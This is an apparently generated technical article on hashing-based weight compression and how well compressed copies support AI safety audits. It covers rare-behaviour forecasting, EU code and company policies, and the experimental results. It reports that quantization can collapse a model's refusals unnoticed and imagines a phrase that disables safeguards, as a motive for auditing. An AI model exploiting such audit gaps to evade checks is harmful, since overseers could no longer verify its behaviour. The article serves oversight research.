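# Hashing-based compression of neural network weights and the fidelity that safety audits need

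## What a safety audit needs from a model's weights

Hashing-based compression methods shrink a neural network using a hash function, a fixed rule that sends each input to a seemingly random slot in a smaller table. Engineers use it either to make many of the network's connections share one stored number or to reduce a trained network to a small random summary. These methods matter for AI safety mostly because auditors, who examine a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have to run, store and sometimes share very large files, and a smaller copy would make this easier. The copy would help much less if it behaved differently from the original in the unusual cases that the audit is meant to find.

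### Weights, and how much room they take

A neural network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the network computes. Most are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers by a matrix, applies a simple fixed function to the result and passes the new list, called its activations, to the next layer. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, and a large language model can contain hundreds of matrices of about that size.

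A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j, where z_i is the score of token i, so no token has a probability of exactly zero. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities (some software first removes the least likely tokens), adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this random draw, the same prompt can lead to different responses.

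A model's size in bytes is its number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. *LegoLM* (Bingham, 2026) gives the usual example of 7 billion weights, which take 28 GB at 32 bits each and 14 GB at 16. A model with a trillion weights takes 2 TB at 16 bits each and about 500 GB at 4, a compression factor of 4.

### Ways to make the file smaller

Pruning sets some weights to zero and stores only the rest, which leaves a sparse network. The file shrinks by less than the share of zeros because it also has to record the positions of the remaining weights.

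Quantization, the usual way to compress language models, stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to one of them, usually with a separate scale for each small group of weights.

Lossless compression, the kind used in zip files, uses statistical regularities in the data to store it in fewer bits, and the original can be recovered exactly. How much space it saves depends on how regular the original data is.

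Hashing comes in two forms. In hashed weight sharing, a hash function maps each weight's position in the matrix to a slot in a much shorter table, and all connections mapped to the same slot use the one value stored there, up to a sign. If the 16.8 million positions above are mapped to a table of one million slots, about 17 of them share each slot on average. These collisions save space, and the hash function can recompute which positions share a slot, so that list doesn't need to be stored. The other form starts from a finished model and makes a sketch, a small randomized summary from which one can estimate some properties of the full list of weights. Many different sets of weights produce the same sketch, so one generally cannot recover the original weights from it.

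A cryptographic hash serves a different purpose from the hashing used to compress weights. It turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 32 bytes in the common SHA-256 standard, that changes if any bit of the file changes. Two auditors can compare fingerprints to confirm that they hold the same 2 TB file, but they cannot rebuild the file from its fingerprint. Nor can they use fingerprints to judge how similar two models are, because a quantized copy that gives nearly the same answers as its original has an entirely unrelated fingerprint.

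### What auditors do with the weights

Auditors most often run the model on test prompts and read its outputs. For this, a copy has to preserve the output probabilities but not the weights. For example, if someone reorders the units in a layer and rearranges the neighbouring matrices to match, nearly every number in those matrices moves but the outputs stay the same.

That same shuffle would ruin an inspection of the model's internals. Researchers look for patterns in the weights, or they train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect some property from the activations, such as whether the model represents a statement as false. A probe trained on the original model relies on particular quantities being in particular positions. A copy intended for this work therefore has to preserve internal structure as well as outputs, which is a much stricter requirement. Auditors do ask for this kind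 of access, and under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), evaluation teams get activations, logits and gradients where appropriate. A gradient measures how much a result would change if a given number changed slightly, but in a network with hashed weight sharing, changing the weight of one connection also changes the weights of all the others that share its slot.

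Auditors may also want to keep a model so that someone can investigate new questions about it later. Suppose that in 2030 a researcher discovers a phrase that disables the safeguards of a whole generation of models, and wants to know whether a model retired in 2026 had the same weakness. Old test results won't help, because nobody tried the phrase. Providers who sign the EU code keep documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. This documentation covers the model's architecture, integration into larger systems, evaluations and safety mitigations, but not its weights. Since no one knows the later question in advance, no one can say which features of the weights are safe to discard. Only a copy that preserves every bit is certain to be good enough, although a lossy one may be enough for a particular question.

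### Why rare behaviour matters

If a model gives a dangerous answer in one response out of 100,000, an auditor who runs 1,000 prompts, one response each, has about a 1% chance of seeing even one. A service that produces 100,000 responses a day would average one such answer a day, and a service that produces a billion would average 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily.

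An overall rate of one in 100,000 can arise in very different ways. Perhaps every prompt of a certain kind carries the same tiny chance of a bad response. Or perhaps the model fails every time, but only when a prompt contains some unusual phrase, and one prompt in 100,000 does. Jones and colleagues handle both by asking about each query separately. They define its elicitation probability, p(x), as the probability that a response sampled for query x shows the behaviour in question. The chance of at least one bad response across n queries is then

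1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

If every query independently has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million queries is above 99.99%. If only a few unusual queries carry the risk, the chance of a failure depends almost entirely on whether one of them is among the million.

Elicitation probabilities are useful because an auditor can measure them on queries that have not yet produced a failure. Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of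 ten of the actual value. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and its forecasts can change depending on which queries are in the test set.

It also shows what a compressed copy would have to reproduce accurately. The forecast depends entirely on ten numbers, most of them likely to be small probabilities, which can easily change without anyone noticing. Suppose the token that would open a harmful answer has a probability of one in 100,000, and compression raises its score by 2.3. Because the formula exponentiates the scores, the token becomes about ten times as likely, while every other token loses less than one part in 10,000 of its probability. A benchmark based on the model's most likely answer would show no change. This example is only a calculation, and measurements would be needed to find out whether compression produces errors of this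 kind, and how often.

### The product, the stand-in and the archive copy

A compressed model can enter an audit in three roles, and most confusion about whether compression is "safe" comes from mixing them up.

The compressed model may be the product. If a company serves a 4-bit version to its customers, the audit should test that version directly, however closely it matches the 16-bit original. The evidence for this comes from quantization, since no one appears to have published a safety evaluation of a hashed or sketched model. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports cases in which a quantized model passed its quality checks, sometimes with better scores than before, while its refusal of harmful requests collapsed. The paper recommends running safety tests alongside quality tests, whereas many pipelines treat a good quality score as a reason to run fewer safety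 tests or to run them later.

When a model is too expensive or too closely guarded to test directly, auditors can test a compressed copy, called a stand-in, and draw conclusions about the original. Those conclusions depend on fidelity, which is how closely the copy's outputs match the original's. A dangerous answer from the copy might be an artefact of compression, and a clean result might mean only that compression erased the dangerous behaviour. Missing that behaviour is worse than raising a false alarm, which at least prompts someone to investigate.

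A lossy archive copy does little harm while the original survives, because anyone in doubt can compare the two. Once the original is gone, nobody can check the copy's answers against it.

The same file can end up in all of these roles. A developer might serve a 4-bit version, lend it to an outside auditor as a smaller substitute for the 16-bit model, and years later find that it is the only version left. Tests that were sound for the first purpose would not establish that the file is fit for the other two.

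### Which version the rules cover

The EU code is the most detailed published answer. It is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories listed on the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The code's safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting estimate that it affects about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

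In the code's glossary, "model" generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced, their counterparts with few or no safety mitigations, and any in wide use. A quantized version that handles most of a company's traffic would therefore count. Providers report to the EU's AI Office on the versions on the market and how their risks and mitigations differ. If a deliberate change materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable, the provider must complete a new full assessment before releasing the change. The code's examples of relevant changes are further training, additional tools and more computation at the time of use, but not compression. The list is only illustrative, but the omission leaves the provider to judge whether quantization has changed the model materially, which is hard to do without running the tests.

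A compressed model may not need its own independent external evaluation. The European Commission's code exempts a "similarly safe or safer" model, and it makes such comparisons version by version. To qualify, a version must score no higher than an already assessed one on light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and there must be no foreseeable new risk scenario and no known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. A compressed copy will often meet the benchmark condition because it performs slightly worse. The other conditions are harder to meet, because a provider aware of the quantization results would struggle to argue that a loss of refusals was unforeseeable.

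Company policies are looser. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, risk reports cover every publicly deployed model and some internal ones. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together where it can justify the grouping, and a quantized version would be a natural candidate for grouping with its original. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI evaluates the models in scope during development and before deployment. According to *Scope of testing*, an unofficial copy of part of OpenAI's safety report on o1, outside testers worked on a near-final version, and OpenAI judged that the frontier test results applied to the release because the later changes were incremental.

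Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models and seven hosts that serve other companies' models. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model being served is the one described in the safety documents. The study counts quantization, like further training, as a change to the model itself, and a main shortcoming among the hosts was that they did not fully disclose such changes. Anyone who had both the audited and the served weight files could compare their cryptographic hashes to check that they match, but a customer who uses the model over the internet never receives a weight file.

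## Training a network whose weights are shared by hashing

A network with hashed weight sharing is small before training begins and never has a full-size version, whereas most compressed models are trained at full size and then shrunk. Engineers choose the layer sizes, use a hash function to determine which connections share a weight, and train the shared weights on data. What an auditor can learn from such a network about a separate, larger model depends on what the network was trained on.

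### One stored number, many connections

Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2015) introduced the design, which they called HashedNets, in *Compressing Neural Networks with the Hashing Trick*. They wanted models that would fit on phones, when a top-end phone had 1 GB of memory.

For each layer the file holds K numbers, w₁ to w_K. A hash function h takes a connection's row i and column j and returns a slot from 1 to K, and a separate hash function ξ returns +1 or −1. The weight of the connection from input j to output i is then

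V_ij = ξ(i, j) × w_h(i, j).

Chen and colleagues call V a virtual matrix, since the file never contains it. The software works out each entry when it needs one. Given incoming activations a_j, the layer computes

z_i = Σ_j ξ(i, j) × w_h(i, j) × a_j

for each output i, and then replaces any negative result with zero, a rule known as ReLU.

This example uses a layer with four inputs, four outputs and four stored values: w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −1, w₃ = 2 and w₄ = 1.5. Each cell below gives the sign and slot that the hash functions returned, and the resulting weight.

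| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output 1 | +w₂ = −1 | −w₄ = −1.5 | +w₁ = 0.5 | +w₃ = 2 |
| Output 2 | −w₁ = −0.5 | +w₃ = 2 | −w₂ = 1 | +w₁ = 0.5 |
| Output 3 | +w₃ = 2 | +w₁ = 0.5 | +w₄ = 1.5 | −w₂ = 1 |
| Output 4 | −w₄ = −1.5 | −w₂ = 1 | −w₁ = −0.5 | +w₃ = 2 |

The layer's sixteen connections share four stored weights, which gives a compression factor of 4. Random hashing distributes the connections unevenly, so five connections use slot 1 and only three use slot 4. If the incoming activations are 1, 1, 1 and 2, output 1 is −1 − 1.5 + 0.5 + 4 = 2, and the other three outputs are 3.5, 6 and 3.

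Training adjusts the stored values. In an ordinary network, the gradient for one connection's weight is δ_i × a_j, where δ_i measures how much the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) changes with output i. In a hashed network a stored value sits on many connections at once, so its gradient is the signed sum over all of them:

∂Loss/∂w_k = Σ ξ(i, j) × δ_i × a_j, over every connection (i, j) in slot k.

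Suppose the four values of δ are 1, −1, 2 and −1. The five connections in slot 1 then contribute 1, 1, −2, 2 and 1 to the gradient, which add up to 3. A training step subtracts the gradient times a small learning rate, so with a rate of 0.1 the stored value w₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The −2 came from the connection between input 4 and output 2, and on its own it would have raised w₁ to 0.7, but the other four contributions outweighed it. Training repeats this summing many times, and a connection that matters only on unusual inputs has little influence on the shared value.

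Because of the random signs, the interference between unrelated connections that share a weight cancels out when averaged over the choice of hash functions. Chen and colleagues took the signs from feature hashing, an older method for compressing long lists of word counts into short ones. The method works best when most inputs are zero, since a zero input adds no interference, and ReLU produces many zeros.

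### What the early experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested hashed networks on eight sets of small images. They compared them mainly with an ordinary network that had fewer units and the same number of stored weights. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network got wrong, for networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 virtual units. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, BG-IMG puts digits on top of background pictures, and RECT consists of images of rectangles to be sorted into two classes. The last column is for hashed networks that were also trained on the outputs of a full-size network.

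| Dataset | Compression factor | Ordinary network, equal storage | Hashed | Hashed, plus full network's outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 8 | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| MNIST | 64 | 6.28 | 2.79 | 2.65 |
| BG-IMG | 8 | 20.93 | 22.57 | 18.92 |
| BG-IMG | 64 | 32.64 | 26.41 | 26.17 |
| RECT | 8 | 23.91 | 27.06 | 22.93 |
| RECT | 64 | 34.37 | 31.77 | 30.43 |

At a compression factor of 64, the file holds half a bit per connection, and plain hashing beat the ordinary network on all eight datasets. At a factor of 8, it did worse on RECT, BG-IMG and one other dataset. Its lead also shrank in deeper networks. With three hidden layers and a factor of 64, the MNIST error was 1.99% for hashing and 2.69% for the ordinary network.

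Lin, Song and Yang (2019) confirmed the MNIST result in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Hashing-Based Neural Nets*, training each kind of network from 50 random starting points. At a compression factor of 64, hashed networks averaged 2.80% error and ordinary ones 6.09%. At 128, the averages were 4.20% and 10.28%. They also tried compressing the first weight matrix by adding a very thin layer, which saves about as much storage. At a factor of 8, this did slightly better than hashing (1.32% error against 1.44%), but at 64 it did much worse (5.03% against 2.80%), so hashing was the better choice only when storage was very tight.

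Chen and colleagues also reversed the experiment, fixing storage at the size of an ordinary network with 50 units per hidden layer and enlarging the virtual network. Without enlargement, hashing only hurt accuracy, because connections had to share weights and the network gained no units in return. Enlarging the virtual network eightfold reduced the MNIST error from 3% to 1.61% with the same number of stored weights. The best results came at eight to sixteen times the original width, and further growth tended to increase the error. Apparently, a small number of stored weights gives better accuracy when shared across a wide network than when used without sharing in a narrow one.

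The hash function determines which weights share a value before training starts, and some groupings force worse compromises than others. Shi, Feng and Zhu (2016), in *Functional Hashing for Compressing Neural Networks*, found that HashedNets lost little accuracy on some tasks and a lot on others. Working at Baidu, they tried the method on a model that matches search queries to web pages, with about 45 billion training samples. At a compression factor of 4, plain hashing performed worse than the full network, while their own version came close to it. Their version looks up four stored values for each weight and combines them with a tiny extra network, so two weights rarely have all four values in common. They suspected that plain hashing did worse because it had made the entries of frequent but unrelated words share values.

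### Blocks, tiles and one table for the whole network

HashedNets are slow because processors read memory in runs of neighbouring numbers, and hashing scatters neighbouring weights all over the shared table. Later work kept the sharing but applied it to runs of weights. *Slim Embedding Layers for Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2017) shared short runs of numbers, and ROBE (random offset block embedding) hashes only the block number. To read the fifth weight in a block, the software finds where the block starts in the shared table and reads the fifth number from there. ROBE's designers used it on embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for every word or product a model handles. According to *In defense of parameter sharing for model-compression* (Desai and Shrivastava, 2023), this kind of sharing shrank 100 GB of embeddings in a recommendation model to 10 MB without loss of quality.

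*Efficient Model Compression with Random Operation Access Specific Tile (ROAST) Hashing* (Desai, Zhou and Shrivastava, 2022) extends weight sharing by hashing to every part of a network. ROAST cuts each weight matrix into rectangular tiles, shaped to match the block that the multiplication routine reads at once, and hashes each tile to a starting point in a table of shared weights. The entire network uses one table, whereas HashedNets have one per layer. Because layers need weights of different magnitudes, ROAST multiplies the values it reads by a fixed scale for each layer, proportional to 1/√n, where n is the layer's number of inputs.

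They argue for a common table by treating sharing as a way of sketching the full list of weights. A layer with its own small table has many collisions, and pooling the tables spreads them out. If the layers' weights have about the same overall magnitude, the error variance with one common table is no larger than with separate ones. The variances are equal if the separate tables are all the same size, so the advantage of a common table is that nobody has to work out how to divide the storage well among the layers.

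They tested ROAST on BERT-base, a language model with 108 million weights, by training it to classify tweets, news and reviews. The compressed network matched or beat the uncompressed one on all five datasets at compression factors of 10 and 100, and matched it on three at 1,000. These results are less dramatic than they sound, because neither network had gone through the long first stage of training on general text that gives BERT most of its ability. Repeating that stage was too expensive. One of the datasets also has only 9,000 training examples, so a network of 108 million weights has far more capacity than it can use there and can lose most of it without a noticeable drop in performance. The conference version, *Hardware-Aware Compression with Random Operation Access Specific Tile (ROAST) Hashing* (2023), claims a more modest 10 to 100 times less memory.

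### Making the shared table stable

Desai and Shrivastava found two faults in ROAST and called the repaired version STABLE-RPS (RPS stands for randomized parameter sharing).

One fault comes from the scales. If a connection's weight is λ times a stored value, λ enters the gradient of the stored value and then enters again when the software reads the updated value back. The connection's own contribution to its change therefore grows with λ². In ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the scales ran from 1 to 5, so some weights could move about 25 times as far in one step as they would without sharing. Gradient descent on a smooth loss is safe for learning rates up to 2/L, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes. Desai and Shrivastava prove that sharing lowers this limit to 2/(L × S), where S is the largest sum of λ² over the connections in any one slot. Dividing each slot's gradient by its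 own sum of λ² restores the original limit. (Their main experiments use a slightly different divisor, because a bug had made this one look worse. Once they fixed the bug, it did better.)

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, ROAST scored 10%, which is what random guessing would score, when the stored values started out too small. STABLE-RPS gave nearly the same accuracy whatever the starting size. The two were about equally accurate at well-chosen settings, so the repair's main benefit is more reliable training.

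The other fault is that ROAST and HashedNets have collisions even when the table is as large as the network. If a hash function sends n weights independently to n slots, about 37% of the slots stay empty and others are overcrowded. STABLE-RPS numbers the weights from 0 and cuts the list into runs of length m, the size of the table. It then uses a hash function u to rotate each run as a whole:

slot(x) = (u(⌊x/m⌋) + x mod m) mod m.

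Sixteen weights and four slots make four runs. If u returns 2 for the run holding weights 0 to 3, those weights go to slots 2, 3, 0 and 1. Every run uses each slot exactly once, so each slot serves four connections, compared with between three and five in the worked example above. With as many slots as weights, there is only one run, no two weights share a slot, and the result is an ordinary network.

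The table shows the accuracy of STABLE-RPS, as a range over five starting sizes. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories, and VGG-11 is another image classifier.

| Compression factor | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100, VGG-11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.33 | 91.2–91.4% | 68.1–68.9% |
| 10 | 87.0–87.4% | 65.8–66.5% |
| 100 | 74.9–75.8% | 57.3–58.2% |
| 1,000 | 52.1–54.8% | 23.4–23.7% |

These factors leave out the biases and normalization parameters, which Desai and Shrivastava did not compress. The omission usually makes little difference, but the standard ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 parameters, of which roughly 1,400 are uncompressed. At a nominal factor of 1,000, the uncompressed parameters outnumber the 270 or so shared values by about five to one, so the true factor is nearer 160.

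### Why sharing beat pruning

Desai and Shrivastava also ran more than 1,300 experiments comparing STABLE-RPS with pruning, with both methods fixing the network's structure before training or early in training. Some of the pruning methods remove weights at random. Others score the untrained weights, by their size or by their effect on the loss for a sample of data, and remove those with the lowest scores. Lottery ticket rewinding, which requires the most computation, trains the network, removes the smallest quarter of the weights, resets the rest to their values from early in training, and repeats.

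Weight sharing beat random pruning at every compression factor. It matched or beat pruning methods that score weights before training, with the clearest lead at high compression. Lottery ticket rewinding did better than sharing at low compression but worse at high compression, even though rewinding uses far more information about the network. The comparison counts the remaining weights but not the storage needed to record their positions, so if anything it favours pruning.

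In an embedding table with a row of 100 numbers for each word, pruning more than 99% of the table leaves less than one number per row on average. Some words are then left with only zeros, and the network cannot tell them apart. Sharing weights by hashing keeps every row full, and two rows are almost never the same. In a deep network, heavy pruning also cuts units off from their neighbours and can remove every weight in a layer, so that no information gets through. This problem, called layer collapse, occurred with lottery ticket rewinding at high compression.

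The paper also offers a mathematical argument. Take a list of n numbers, x₁ to x_n, and try to estimate its squared length, Σ x_i², from only m numbers. Random pruning keeps m of the entries and multiplies their sum of squares by n/m. Sharing adds the entries into m slots with random signs, then squares and sums the slots. Both are right on average. Their Theorem 4 gives the variances:

Pruning: (n/m − 1) × Σ x_i⁴ − (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) × Σ_{i≠j} x_i² x_j²

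Sharing: 2(n − m)/(m(n − 1)) × Σ_{i≠j} x_i² x_j²

The formulas assume that m divides n, that the entries are in random order and that the slots come from the STABLE-RPS mapping.

Neither method has the lower variance on every list. Let n = 4 and m = 2. For the list (2, 0, 0, 0), whose squared length is 4, pruning estimates 8 if it keeps the 2, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 16. Sharing always gives exactly 4. For (1, 1, 1, 1), which has the same squared length, pruning is always exact and sharing has a variance of 8. To compare the methods in general, Desai and Shrivastava assume that each entry is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and its own spread. Averaged over such lists, the variance of sharing is never larger than that of pruning, and the two are equal only when all the spreads are equal. Real data are usually uneven, which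 favours sharing.

Their Theorem 5 extends this to a linear model that predicts a quantity y from n inputs, which are assumed to be independent and to have equal spread. Here ρ_i is the correlation of input i with y, and k = n/m is the compression factor. The full model leaves a share 1 − Σ ρ_i² of the variance of y unexplained. With either kind of compression, the smallest achievable unexplained share is 1 − (1/k) × R, where R is that method's estimate of Σ ρ_i².

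Desai and Shrivastava conclude that sharing is better on average when the correlations are uneven, but their formulas support only the weaker claim that its outcome is less variable. Both estimates of R are right on average, so the average unexplained share is the same for the two methods. Suppose that one of four inputs has a correlation of 0.8 with y, the others have none, and two numbers may remain. Random pruning leaves 36% unexplained if it keeps the useful input and 100% if it doesn't, an average of 68%. Sharing leaves 68% every time. A pruning method that could recognize the useful input would leave 36%. So the theorem explains why sharing is less risky than random pruning, but not why it beat informed pruning in the experiments. Disconnected units and collapsed layers explain that better.

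### A guarantee that covers every input

For an audit, a more useful theorem would be one under which a small network gives nearly the same output as a large one on every input, including those nobody has tried. Lin, Song and Yang prove a theorem of this form. They take a random sketching matrix S with s rows, which a hash function can generate, and replace each product Wx in the network with W Sᵀ S x. Only the smaller matrix W Sᵀ needs storing. With high probability over the choice of S, the output then stays within ε of the original's for all inputs of length up to A in a d-dimensional subspace. Apart from logarithmic factors, the theorem asks for a number of rows of the order of

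s = d × q² × L^(2q) × B^(2q+2) × A² / ε²,

where q is the number of hidden layers, B bounds the length of the weight vectors and L is now the steepness of the activation function (1 for ReLU).

The exponents make the theorem impractical. With 32 layers and B = 2, the factor B^(2q+2) alone is 2⁶⁶, about 7 × 10¹⁹, which is far more rows than any network has. The theorem also covers only fully connected networks with rescaled activations, and it gives no guarantee for inputs outside the subspace. Lin and colleagues extend it to smooth curved surfaces of low dimension, which represent real data more realistically. But an attacker looking for a prompt that breaks a model has good reason to try inputs outside the region where ordinary data lie.

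Their result on HashedNets proper concerns training. It assumes that a HashedNet with one hidden layer generated the data, that the inputs follow a normal distribution, and that the learner knows the hash function and the output weights. If the virtual matrix has full rank and training starts close enough to the true stored values, gradient descent will find them. They checked the rank condition in 50 trained networks and it held. This is good evidence that sharing weights does not spoil training, but the result doesn't connect a hashed network with an ordinary network it might be meant to imitate.

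### Hashing in recent language models

No language model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have weight matrices shared by hashing. BERT-base, with 108 million weights, seems to be the largest model anyone has trained that way, and the result was a text classifier, which cannot generate text. The nearest recent work on weight matrices is *Share Your Attention* (2025), which trained language models of 110 million to 729 million weights and cut the number of weights in their attention layers by two thirds. Those layers combine a shared set of matrices in ways learned during training, without a hash function. *LegoLM* shares weights in a larger model, the 7-billion-weight Mistral-7B, but only after training.

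Hashing has spread in lookup tables, where its purpose is to add capacity. DeepSeek's Engram module, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), hashes the last few tokens of the text to fetch rows of learned numbers from large tables. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in two of its blocks, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), as did the earlier Engram-27B.

In these tables, a collision puts two phrases on the same row, so the model gets wrong information about at least one of them. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) notes that a small number of phrases account for most lookups, so collisions among those come up most often. For rare behaviour, the worry is that a rare phrase will share a row with a common one. The common phrase then supplies nearly all of the row's training, and the model may react to the rare phrase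 in ways nobody intended. Engram reduces the risk by looking up each phrase with several hash functions, since two phrases seldom collide in all of them. It also uses a learned gate to reduce the result's influence when it doesn't fit the context. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar defence and splits each table into smaller ones of different sizes. No published test appears to isolate how the remaining collisions affect safety behaviour.

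In *MultiHashFormer*, Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras (2026) measured how much unresolved collisions can harm a language model. They trained models at scales of 100 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights in which each token is identified by several hash values. Tokens may share some of these values but never all. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 1-billion-weight model with four hash functions and about 4,000 slots for each was right 30.27% of the time. With a single hash function, accuracy fell to 4.29%, or 14.30% with four times as many slots. Part of the damage is specific to generating text, because a model that predicts a slot shared by several words cannot determine which one to write.

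A hashed table can also turn out to be useless. The two Metis-1.6 models trained with tables of 1.77 billion and 0.60 billion weights, but *Think Twice* (2026) reports that training closed the gates in both, and the developer released them without the tables. The larger file shrank from 24.35 GB to 20.80 GB, and the model did very slightly better without its table. The next version is to have a table of 50 billion weights. Removing a table changes the model, so an auditor who had tested the Metis files with their tables would want to rerun the tests on the released files.

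### Why a hashed network needs its own audit

A hashed network trained from scratch does not derive its weights from the original network. It is a new model, even if it was trained on the same data and reached similar accuracy. A company that deploys it has to audit it like any other product, and the results are weak evidence about a conventional model trained on the same data.

The difference between two networks' accuracies sets a minimum on how often their answers differ. On CIFAR-10, STABLE-RPS classified about 91.3% of images correctly at a compression factor of 1.33 and 87.3% at a factor of 10, so the two networks must give different answers on at least 4% of the images. They may differ on many more, since two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different images. An audit for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses could not use a stand-in that differs from the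 original on one answer in 25.

Training the hashed network on the original network's outputs links the two more closely. Chen and colleagues did this in a variant they call "dark knowledge", a name from earlier work on training small networks to imitate large ones. They trained the full network, recorded the probabilities it gave each possible answer, and then trained the hashed network to match both those probabilities and the correct labels. With one hidden layer, this lowered the error on all eight datasets at compression factors of both 8 and 64. With three hidden layers, it sometimes raised the error, as on RECT at a factor of 64, where the error went from 29.70% to 32.04%.

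These numbers measure the hashed network's accuracy, but an auditor needs to know how often it agreed with the original, including on the original's mistakes. If the original gets 1.4% of the MNIST images wrong and the hashed network gets 2.65% wrong, the two could disagree on anywhere from 1.25% to 4.05% of the images, depending on how many mistakes they share.

A more basic limit is that this kind of training transfers only behavior that the training inputs elicit from the original network. If the original drops its safeguards when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and no training prompt contains that phrase, the recorded outputs will not directly show the weakness. The hashed network's response to the phrase would be an accident of the compromises made in fitting its shared weights, so neither a safe nor a dangerous response would be evidence about the original.

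Even on prompts that appear in training, the new network reproduces small probabilities poorly. Under the usual training loss, the gradient on a token's score is the difference between the new network's probability for that token and the original's. If the original gives a harmful opening word a probability of one in 100,000 and the new network gives it one in a million, the gradient has a size of only 0.000009. This tenfold gap matters a great deal to an auditor extrapolating from small probabilities, but training will almost always correct larger errors first.

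An auditor could add prompts about weapons, deception or known jailbreaks to the training set, and the hashed network would then probably imitate the original better on those subjects. But someone must first run the original on each prompt to record its outputs, and the auditor can read those outputs directly.

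## Sketching the weights of a finished model

Unlike training a hashed network from scratch, sketching starts from a finished model. The software goes through the model's weights once, adds each into a much smaller table, and keeps only the table. To run the compressed copy, it has to estimate every weight from the table. At useful compression factors, these estimates are so poor that the published methods rely on further training to repair the network, and this training affects what auditors can learn about the original model from the copy.

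### How a count sketch works

The standard method is the count sketch, which Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton introduced in *Finding Frequent Items in Data Streams* (2002). They wanted to find a search engine's most common queries without keeping a counter for each one.

In its simplest form, a count sketch of a list v₁ to v_n is a single row of s slots that all start at zero. A hash function h picks a slot for each position and a second one, ξ, picks a sign, as in HashedNets. To insert v_j, the software adds ξ(j) × v_j to slot h(j). To read v_j back, it multiplies the contents of that slot by ξ(j) again. The two signs cancel for v_j itself, which leaves

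estimate of v_j = v_j + Σ ξ(j) × ξ(l) × v_l, over every other l in the same slot.

Every term in the sum is interference and is as likely to be positive as negative. The estimate is therefore right on average over all possible hash functions, but any actual sketch uses only one set of them.

Suppose a sketch stores the weights 8, 1, −1 and 2 in two slots. The first and third weights go to slot A with signs + and −, and the other two go to slot B, both with sign +. Slot A then holds 8 + 1 = 9, and slot B holds 1 + 2 = 3. Multiplying each slot's total by a weight's sign gives the estimate for that weight, so the four weights come back as 9, 3, −9 and 3. The estimate for the 8 is fairly good, but the −1 in the same slot comes back at nine times its true size.

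To protect against such collisions, a full count sketch has several rows, each with its own hash functions, and returns the median of their estimates. If three rows estimate the weight of −1 as −9, −1.5 and 0, the median is −1.5, whereas the mean is −3.5. Charikar and colleagues chose the median because a collision with a very large entry ruins some of the estimates, and the ruined ones would dominate a mean.

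The size of the interference depends on the whole list. *CountSketches, Feature Hashing and the Median of Three* (Larsen, Pagh and Tětek, 2021) gives the classic bound. With one row, the variance of each estimate is at most ‖v‖²/s, where ‖v‖, the list's norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An estimate is therefore off by 2‖v‖/√s or more at most a quarter of the time. With 2t − 1 rows, the chance that the median is off by that much shrinks exponentially as t grows. But if a neural network's weights are all about the same size and eight of them share each slot, 2‖v‖/√s is 5.7 times the size of a weight.

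### Why it suits some lists and not others

Charikar and colleagues prove a sharper bound for lists dominated by a few entries. If each row has at least 8k slots and there are enough rows, the error is very likely to be at most 8 × √(T/s), where T is the sum of squares of all but the k largest entries. The largest entries drop out of the bound because each collides with any given entry in only a few rows, and those rows have little effect on the median.

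The bound is low for search queries. If the query ranked q occurs in proportion to 1/q, the ten most common queries account for 94% of the sum of squares in a long list, so T is small. In a trained weight matrix, the sum of squares is not concentrated in so few entries. For weights drawn from a normal distribution, the largest 1/64 of them by magnitude account for only about 12% of the sum of squares, so leaving them out hardly improves the bound.

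The same paper gives the number of slots needed to find the k most frequent of m items, when the frequency of the q-th most frequent item is proportional to 1/q^z. If z is above one half, the number of slots is proportional to k and does not depend on m. If z is below one half, it is m^(1−2z) × k^(2z), up to a constant. When all items are equally frequent, z is 0 and the formula gives m, or one slot per item, so there is no saving.

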